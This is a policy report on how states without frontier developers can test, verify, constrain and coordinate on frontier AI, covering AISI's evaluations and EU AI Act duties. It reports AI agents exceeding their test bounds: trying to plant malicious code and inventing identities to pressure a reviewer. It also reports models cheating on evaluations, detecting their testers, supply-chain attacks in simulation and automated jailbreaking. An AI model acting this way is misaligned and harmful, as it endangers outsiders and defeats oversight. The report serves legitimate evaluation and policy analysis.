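# What middle and smaller states can do about frontier AI risks: testing, verification, constraint and coordination

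## The position of states that do not build frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising medical notes, and other firms can build it into their own products. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models. The dangers that worry governments most include help with biological weapons, automated hacking and systems that resist shutdown. These dangers can affect any country where people use the models or that attackers target with them. Most governments therefore face risks from models developed under another country's laws.

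Capability is hard to define in a statute, so some lawmakers instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a unit of AI computing power, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% of that rate, training such a model would take about 29,000 chips a hundred days. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. South Korea uses 10²⁶, but only together with tests of whether the model is state of the art and how severe its risks are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model between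 those two figures is presumed to carry systemic risk under European law but falls outside the Korean category altogether. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because models well behind the frontier will cross it as developers buy more chips.

Training matters so much because it largely determines what a model can do, and the result carries over to every product that uses the model. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can generate them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people may generate them wherever the model is available. A regulator who examines one chatbot or one hospital tool sees a single use of the model and can infer little about its other uses.

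A government can license a training run only if it has authority over the company, inspect one only if it has a right of entry to the data centre and its records, and stop one only if it has a court or police force that can act on the spot. Only the host state has these powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts a June 2026 case in which the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. A state without a developer cannot issue such an order. To influence a developer, it has to rely on things the developer wants from it, such as customers or components.

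### How concentrated frontier AI is

Counts of notable AI models, the crudest measure of countries' positions, show few from outside the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier" because the research group Epoch AI, which compiles the underlying list by hand, includes models for their historical importance or citations as well as for their performance. A model counts towards a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so some models count twice. South Korea's science ministry, in figures relayed by Brookings, gives 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea for the same year. The figures may differ because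 Epoch AI keeps adding models.

Computing power is a better guide to who could train a frontier model next year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving under a fifth for everyone else. The Chinese share is the least certain of these figures, because Epoch AI also estimates, with a very wide range, that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Germany, Japan and France, which once led in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the large AI clusters Epoch AI recorded in May 2025.

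A government that attracts a large data centre may find that the owner is under American jurisdiction. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. That figure includes their chips wherever they are located.

Investment is at least as lopsided. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Brookings compares this with $12.4 billion in China, but warns that the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. The same five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large computing sites, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for another €20 billion from private investors.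 The gap in performance between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in investment. In March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7% ahead, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

Stanford HAI notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. The countries that train frontier models therefore depend on Taiwan, which trains none.

### Middle powers and smaller states

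Canadian officials put forward the term "middle power" during the negotiations that founded the United Nations, to claim a rank between the great powers and the powerless. Eighty years later, the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, finds that the term still has no consensus definition, accepted thresholds or agreed list of members.

Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, sort definitions of a middle power into four groups: those based on a state's function in international bodies, its rank, its behaviour and how it describes itself. Canada and Australia, the classic cases, usually rank between eighth and fifteenth of 195 states, well above the middle, and scholars have tended to leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran, whose economies rank close by, so rank is a less objective test than it looks. Behavioural definitions describe a good international citizen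 that works through multilateral institutions. Robertson and Carr compared that description with two decades of conduct by Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico, found that it no longer set these states apart, and advise scholars to retire the term. Teo (2023), in *The Study of Middle Powers and Their Behaviour*, treats capabilities, identity and behaviour as approaches that can overlap. Harvard's Belfer Center uses a geopolitical test, under which the country must stand between Washington and Beijing without a full formal commitment to either. This would seem to exclude treaty allies such as Japan. *Whose Middle Power Moment?*, published by the South African foreign-policy institute SAIIA, argues that the conventional category fits Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia poorly.

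Writers on AI have mostly gone back to defining middle powers by economic rank. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Anton Leicht uses the term for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that wealth is the wrong criterion, since it excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers anywhere. They instead define a middle power by its position in the AI economy, as a state that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Their data give a reason to prefer this definition. France and Germany rank at or near the top of their index of national weight but have no binding domestic AI law that imposes duties on general-purpose AI, while Brazil ranks twelfth and has three binding instruments in force.

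This report uses the positional definition, under which a middle power is a state other than the United States or China that hosts no leading frontier developer but has weight as a market, supplier, rule-maker or diplomatic actor. This definition does not depend on good citizenship, so most of Robertson and Carr's criticism does not apply to it. The European Union is not a state, but it is included because it makes law for a very large market. A smaller state is one with little market weight and few AI specialists in government, so even a wealthy microstate can be one. The line between the two groups is blurred. Kenya, for example, has regional influence and an ambitious bill but the lowest score in Schwab and colleagues' index.

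France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. On published estimates of training compute, Schwab and colleagues place both companies below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and class both countries as middle powers. The French and Canadian governments could therefore regulate training runs at home, but not one at the frontier. Mistral's independence is also limited by what Brookings describes as a growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft as a financier and customer. If Mistral crossed the Californian threshold next year, France's place in Schwab and colleagues' classification would change, but this would not by itself make Mistral a frontier developer, because the leading companies will have advanced too.

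The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which works at the frontier, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google in its tally of organisations, and Schwab and colleagues include the UK in their twenty middle powers. This report also treats the UK as a middle power. Parliament could pass a law that binds DeepMind's offices and staff in London, while France and Canada have no comparable power over any frontier developer. But Alphabet controls DeepMind's budget and could probably move sensitive work elsewhere if it disliked the law. Parliament has not yet passed such a law. The twelve binding British provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are all in two statutes, on online safety and on crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

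### Five kinds of action

A state that does not build frontier AI can try to test a model, verify a claim, constrain a developer, refuse access or supply, or coordinate with other states. Each requires a different mix of inputs, so a state may be well equipped for one and unable to do another.

| Action | Legal power | Skilled staff | Access | Market or supply weight | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
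| Test a model | Not essential | Machine-learning engineers; experts in biology or hacking | The model, by the developer's permission or by download | Helps to win permission | Share methods and costs |
| Verify a claim | A right to demand records, by law or treaty | Auditors; chip and data-centre engineers | Records, sites, equipment | Helps to obtain consent | Essential if another state made the claim |
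| Constrain a developer | Binding law with penalties that reach a foreign firm | Lawyers and technical staff who can defend a finding | Information from the firm | A market the firm does not want to lose | Make withdrawal costlier for the firm |
| Refuse access or supply | Control over imports, public purchasing or exports | Trade, customs and procurement officials | Knowledge of who uses or buys what | A market or component that others cannot easily replace | Stop rivals from filling the gap |
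| Coordinate | Authority to make commitments and share secrets | Diplomats with technical advisers | Findings worth exchanging | Wins a hearing | Essential |

Testing, or evaluation, measures what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model to find flaws in software, or measure how far it helps a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Verification checks whether a claim or commitment is true, using methods such as audits and certification. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon. An evaluator can send the model new requests and count the refusals, but a verifier also has to establish that the model in the report is the one on sale and that nobody left out the bad results. If a government promises that no company on its territory will train a model above some limit, evaluation is of little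 use because there may be no model to examine, so the evidence has to come from chips, electricity and records.

Testing requires the least legal power. A state with enough staff and computing power can test an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, without the developer's permission. But nobody has to act on the results. Eleven of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have set up a body to evaluate AI. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

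A government can refuse to allow a model into its market or its own offices, or it can refuse to supply something developers need, such as chipmaking equipment. Leicht urges middle powers to find such bottlenecks and use them to bargain for access. Brookings lists what Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American industry, including lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, but advises against using any of it to apply pressure, for fear of the confrontation that would follow. Their disagreement is partly about tone, since Leicht proposes a bargain rather than a threat.

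Coordination can make up for what a state lacks, provided that its partners want the same thing. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told GZERO Media in September 2026 that countries do not share the same views just because they are middle powers. In the same article, Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center thought that groups of middle powers do best on narrow issues.

### Capacity, adoption and strategic interests

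Which of these actions a state takes depends on its regulatory capacity, AI adoption and strategic interests. Regulatory capacity is the legal powers, staff, money, technical skill and access to information that it can apply to AI. AI adoption is how far its firms, households and public services use AI. A country whose hospitals rely on foreign models has more reason to regulate them and more to lose if the supplier leaves. Strategic interests include alliances, trade, industrial policy and the wish to have its own AI companies.

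*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, judges that most middle powers put innovation ahead of governance. The most demanding bills outside the EU come from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, though none has been enacted. Countries with larger AI industries have tended to prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that regulatory ambition falls as a country's AI industry grows, but their mapping cannot establish whether it does.

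Japan faces conflicting influences. It has capable ministries, and an interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies treat ministerial guidance as an instruction to obey. Yet none of the 25 Japanese provisions in their study is hard law. The government wants industry to adopt AI quickly, and it is backing Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. According to Brookings, Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. Washington could respond to an independent middle-power effort by imposing licence conditions on such chips. Japan supplies materials and equipment that American chip companies need, but withholding them would put Noetra's hardware at risk.

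## Testing frontier models

Outside the United States and China, governments have done more to examine general-purpose models than to impose obligations on the companies that build them. They have mostly given this work to AI institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak announced as prime minister in November 2023, is one of the largest and best funded. Its record shows how much a state can achieve by testing models when money is not the main obstacle.

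*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reports that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. They come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. By May 2026 the government had backed the institute with £360 million. Mint's column *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That equals nearly two years of spending at the rate Mint estimates. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation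 (CAISI), gets about $10 million a year.

AISI has no statutory mandate. Ministers once promised to put it on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a new law and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Keeping the regulator separate would probably help AISI, because developers have less reason to be frank with a tester that can punish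 them.

### Getting hold of a model

AISI needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model, one whose parameters the developer does not release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI already had early access to recent core models from companies including Google DeepMind. In October Narayan reported several weeks of talks with the developers and the US government "to retain access", and confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say what had put the access at risk. If the US government has to take part in such talks, a state needs good relations with it as well as with the companies.

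Few governments are in that position. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The EU later negotiated an offer of access, but most governments had none, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026).

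Schwab and colleagues note that even outside evaluators who get access to a model report having days rather than weeks to test it. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may volunteer to give US agencies 30 days with a model before its release. Technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier draft with a longer period. A tight deadline rules out some tests. Evaluators can send a model thousands of prompts in a day, but they need much longer to find out whether novices learn dangerous laboratory skills from it.

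The developer also decides how much the testers can see. AISI is allowed to switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, which ordinary customers cannot do, but its researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. They can see that a model gives a dangerous answer but cannot trace it to the training data.

### From a risk to a result

Testers next have to choose which risks to examine. AISI concentrates on cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. A state's choice depends on whom it can hire, because only a specialist can judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work. It also depends on whether the state has vetted staff and protected computers, because testers who obtain such advice then hold dangerous instructions. A small institute could begin with less sensitive questions, such as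 whether a system identifies itself as an AI when a user asks. AISI published a five-language benchmark for this in June 2026.

The testers then turn the risk into a task they can score. For cyber attacks, AISI began in 2023 with questions to chatbots and went on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. As models improved, it built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. It has two, "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, and "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system and has seven. To finish either, a model needs several skills and has to follow a plan across the steps. Writing such tasks takes skilled staff, but AISI has publicly released its testing software, Inspect, and dozens of ready-made evaluations. A state that relies on public tests runs the risk that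 developers have trained their models on them.

A full evaluation covers the model with and without its safeguards. Testers need to know both how hard the safeguards are to break and what an attacker could get from the model after breaking them. The Star describes four AISI experts who asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a method. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. Measuring the time gives a government some idea of how much effort a determined attacker would need, although most attackers lack AISI's tools.

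Computing power limits what testers can learn about a model's abilities. AISI's paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at different levels of computing power. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power that the model used during the test. If S is the average number of steps completed and C the computing power, then

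S ≈ a + b log₁₀ C,

where a and b depend on the model and the range. Each tenfold increase in C adds about b steps. An institute that can afford only a tenth of AISI's computing power will therefore record about b fewer steps for the same model, and may call it safer than it is. The researchers saw no plateau, so even AISI cannot tell where a model's ability ends. In its tests of Mythos Preview it allowed 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and The Decoder reports that performance was still rising at that limit. AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. It has since released a tool that saves money by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

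In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

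Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with a rate from about 31% to 83%. The apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of an improvement. It also means that a government cannot rely on a single test before release, since the developer may keep changing the model under the same name. The results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations, because AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to vulnerable networks.

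Testers also have to check that a score measures what it appears to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all its cyber evaluations, so staff have to read the records of a run to see how the model reached its answer. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In April an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators, although AISI had tried to hide both. The agent was running in a sandbox, the isolated environment AISI uses for such tests. If a model behaves better because it recognises an evaluation, the result will be too favourable.

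Ministers need a human comparison to interpret a model's score. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones". This indicates the task's difficulty, but not how often an expert would succeed. For biological risks, evaluators can run a human uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others without it. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps. Such a study needs volunteers, supervisors and sometimes a laboratory. Schwab and colleagues found uplift testing in only two of the provisions they examined, one in the EU's code of practice and one in AISI's description of its own approach.

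AISI published its first findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. Secrecy is reasonable when a report would show attackers how to break a safeguard, but other states then have to take AISI's conclusions on trust.

The developer decides what to do with the findings. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team that simulates attacks on models, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. They benefit from cooperating because the expert testing makes their products harder to misuse. Yet AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and companies do not have to delay a release because of its findings. Developers told the British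 committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

### The July 2026 incident

For some cyber tests, AISI gave agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one such evaluation in July. Staff ran a challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it. AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm.

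Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to future behaviour because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and messages on a public site that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. AISI has not established how far the agents treated the situation as fictional, or how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

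The test's design was partly responsible. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires evaluators to justify any internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task has a solution.

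The incident gives every other government more to guard against when it tests models. An institute with more than 100 specialists took three days to notice the activity, so a much smaller one could miss it altogether. An agent tested on the open internet could also use the state's computers to attack people in another country. Cutting the connection removes most of this danger but makes the test less realistic, because a human attacker would have internet access.

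AISI has since studied the same kind of behaviour in simulation. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on.

### Institutes in six other countries

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India also have AI institutes. By May 2026, AISI was still the only institute outside the United States to have received Mythos Preview for safety testing. None of the other six can force a developer to act on a test result. They differ in what they contribute and in whether anyone in their country has a duty to test.

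| Country | Testing work | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The state tests models with the developers' agreement | Suppliers to government, through purchasing rules |
| Canada | The state tests models with the developers' agreement; the institute is expanding | None on developers |
| Singapore | Publishes testing methods, including the AI Verify framework and a 2026 starter kit | None; the government has undertaken to test frontier models itself |
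| India | Publishes guidelines; a committee has proposed red-teaming and audits in finance | None on developers |
| Australia | Opened its institute in 2026; shares research with AISI | Public agencies in New South Wales |
| South Korea | Has an institute; hosted an international meeting on evaluation in July 2026 | Possibly developers, under a 2025 law |

Japan gets the most from government purchasing. Under a 2026 guideline, ministries use check sheets to make suppliers of generative AI show that they have tested their systems. The ministries check again before release and after any major update. These checks do not apply to companies that do not sell to the government.

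Canada's government plans to expand its institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, and the national research council has been advertising for people to evaluate frontier models. Canada may find it harder to get access to the models than to hire staff. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

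New South Wales requires state agencies to use an assessment framework that covers whether a system resists shutdown and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. A department buying a chatbot can hardly find this out alone. It will need evidence from the developer or from a body such as Australia's new institute, which agreed with AISI in May 2026 to exchange research and work together on evaluation methods.

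Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about South Korea. In their detailed findings, they count Article 30 of the country's 2025 AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model, but in their summary they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. Article 30 is therefore at best a doubtful example of such a duty.

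Schwab and colleagues' wider mapping suggests that governments often ask for tests without saying who should check them or what counts as a pass. They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions. Only six of these provisions are in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow for an independent third party, though some of the thirty offer self-assessment as an alternative. Most of the provisions that name a safety test set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. A company could therefore comply in full by running a weak test on its own model and reporting that it had done so.

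Many of the provisions also apply to the wrong party for frontier risks. Forty-three apply to deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, and 40 to providers. A hospital can test whether its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it lacks the staff and access to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Another 23 provisions set up institutes, toolkits and similar arrangements without requiring anyone to run a test. No national institute in the study has enforcement powers.

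Governments also seem to find it easier to open an institute than to equip it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information available by the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The method may understate what some countries can do, because classified tests are harder to see from outside than published strategies or new offices.

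### Joint testing

The institutes exchange methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its participants include the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and, nominally, the United States. Chatham House calls it a loose network for sharing information that is not designed for political action. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. The British prime minister has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion at the G20.

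Institutes need common methods because they can get different results from the same model. AISI has shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. If one institute stops an agent after 10 million tokens and another lets it run to 100 million, they could disagree about whether it is dangerous although neither has made a mistake. Agents are also harder to compare than chatbots because small differences at an early step can cause two runs to diverge. In 2025 the institutes ran a joint exercise to improve the testing of agents, with tasks on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks.

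Smaller groups have produced findings about particular models. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, which required OpenAI's consent. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat that assessment, so other governments need not rely on the British and American result.

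### Open-weight models

A state needs no permission to test an open-weight model, so it can take as long as it likes. Its staff can remove the safeguards, repeat another institute's test or train the model further to see what new abilities emerge. These models are the obvious place to start for an institute that has no agreement with any developer.

Open-weight models are also close enough to the frontier to be worth testing. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate covers only cyber capability, so the gap in biology or persuasion could be quite different.

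Governments can treat the gap between closed and open-weight models as warning time. When AISI finds a new ability in a closed model, it can expect a model with a similar ability to be available for download within months. On the July estimate, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's April 2026 abilities between August and November that year. The forecast is rough, because rivals may take longer to match a restricted model than they took to match the models AISI used for the comparison. A state that learns of AISI's results early still has time to repair vulnerable systems, if AISI shares enough detail.

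A government cannot recall an open-weight model after a bad test result. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or suspend the service, but no developer can control copies of open weights on other people's computers. The safest time to test an open-weight model is therefore before its release, but the state then needs the developer's permission. Many of these models have Chinese developers, and AISI's relationships with American companies are of little help with them.

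Developers can try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models and removed hazardous abilities selectively. The protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Testers who examine only the released version may therefore miss hazardous abilities that a competent user could give it through fine-tuning.

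## Binding duties on foreign developers

Tests can show a government what a model can do, but the developer still decides what happens next. To change that, the government needs a law that applies to companies whose staff and computers are in another country. Such laws usually attach duties to market entry. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. South Korea's AI law covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Schwab and colleagues found no other law in their twenty jurisdictions that already imposes economy-wide risk duties on model developers.

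Both laws also require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, although South Korea's law applies this only to companies above certain thresholds. Companies can then no longer claim that nobody in the country answers for the model. The regulator has someone to send questions and orders to, though it does not gain control over a laboratory in California.

### From market entry to a fine

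The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for providers, its term for companies that develop a model and place it on the market. Under Article 53, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, pass information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The second tier covers models with systemic risk, as defined in Article 51. A provider whose model meets the compute threshold must notify the European Commission.

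Article 55 then adds four duties, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells: testing the model adversarially (deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assessing and reducing systemic risks, protecting the model against cyber attacks, and reporting serious incidents. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

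The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can enforce the duties in stages. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the sequence:

1. Under Article 91, the office requests documents and other information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
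3. Under Article 93, it can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider, including for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation.

JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that providers have a right to be heard before most decisions, except in emergencies. The office can also inspect premises and interview people, but Mondaq describes those powers only for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. EU officials have no right of entry in California, so for an American developer the evaluation matters more than the inspection.

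Outsiders can start an inquiry, but the route depends on who they are. The public complaint tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), so a citizen who suspects that a developer skipped its safety tests cannot use it. A company that builds products on the model can complain under Article 89(2), and the developer's own staff and contractors can report anonymously through a separate tool. Staff are probably the better source on safety, because customers seldom see how a developer tested its model.

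The maximum fine for a model provider is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover:

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 × R),

where R is turnover in the preceding financial year. The percentage sets the limit once R exceeds €500 million. Suppose a developer had sales of €10 billion in its last full year, but its latest month of sales, multiplied by twelve, gives a run rate of €25 billion. The maximum fine is €300 million. Someone who used the run rate would get €750 million, two and a half times the legal limit. The percentage therefore weighs less on a company that is growing quickly, because the calculation looks back to a year in which it was smaller. Press reports sometimes quote a limit of 7% of turnover, but that applies to other violations of the Act.

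A corrective order could harm a developer more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought having to stop using a system until the company could prove compliance would hurt more than a single payment.

### Which models cross the threshold

Developers can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. For each parameter and each token of training text, a model performs about two operations to process the text and four more to adjust the parameters. This gives

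C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Some models use only part of their network for any one token, and for these N counts only the active parameters.

Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so regulators would presume that the model carries systemic risk. To stay below that threshold, the developer could train the same model on no more than about 4.2 trillion tokens. The model's training compute is only 36% of the 10²⁶ operations in South Korea's Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details of the Korean law. The developer would have to use almost 42 trillion tokens to reach the Korean threshold, and even then the safety duty would apply only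 if the model also met the decree's tests of technical level and risk.

The formula covers the main training run and can leave out later stages, such as reinforcement learning, so the true total may be higher. Regulators also have trouble checking the total, because developers of closed models often keep N and D secret. Such a threshold therefore depends on the developer's honesty, at least until someone requests the records. Schwab and colleagues note that both laws also let authorities designate a model, which could cover a dangerous model that is cheap to train.

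### The code of practice and its limits

Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 fills much of this gap. Its safety and security chapter sets out the risks to assess, including major accidents, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. It also commits signatories not to proceed under certain conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

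The code binds only companies that sign it. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but Schwab and colleagues point out that signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally published, can do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, removed the Commission's power to make the code apply to everyone. A developer that refuses to sign still has to comply with Article 55, but it can argue that some other method is good enough, and the AI Office would have to show why it is not.

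It is also unclear whether the law requires external testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. Schwab and colleagues read the rules as not requiring this. If they are right, a developer that relies on its own staff may still comply.

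Civil-society groups make a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

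### Enforcement since August 2026

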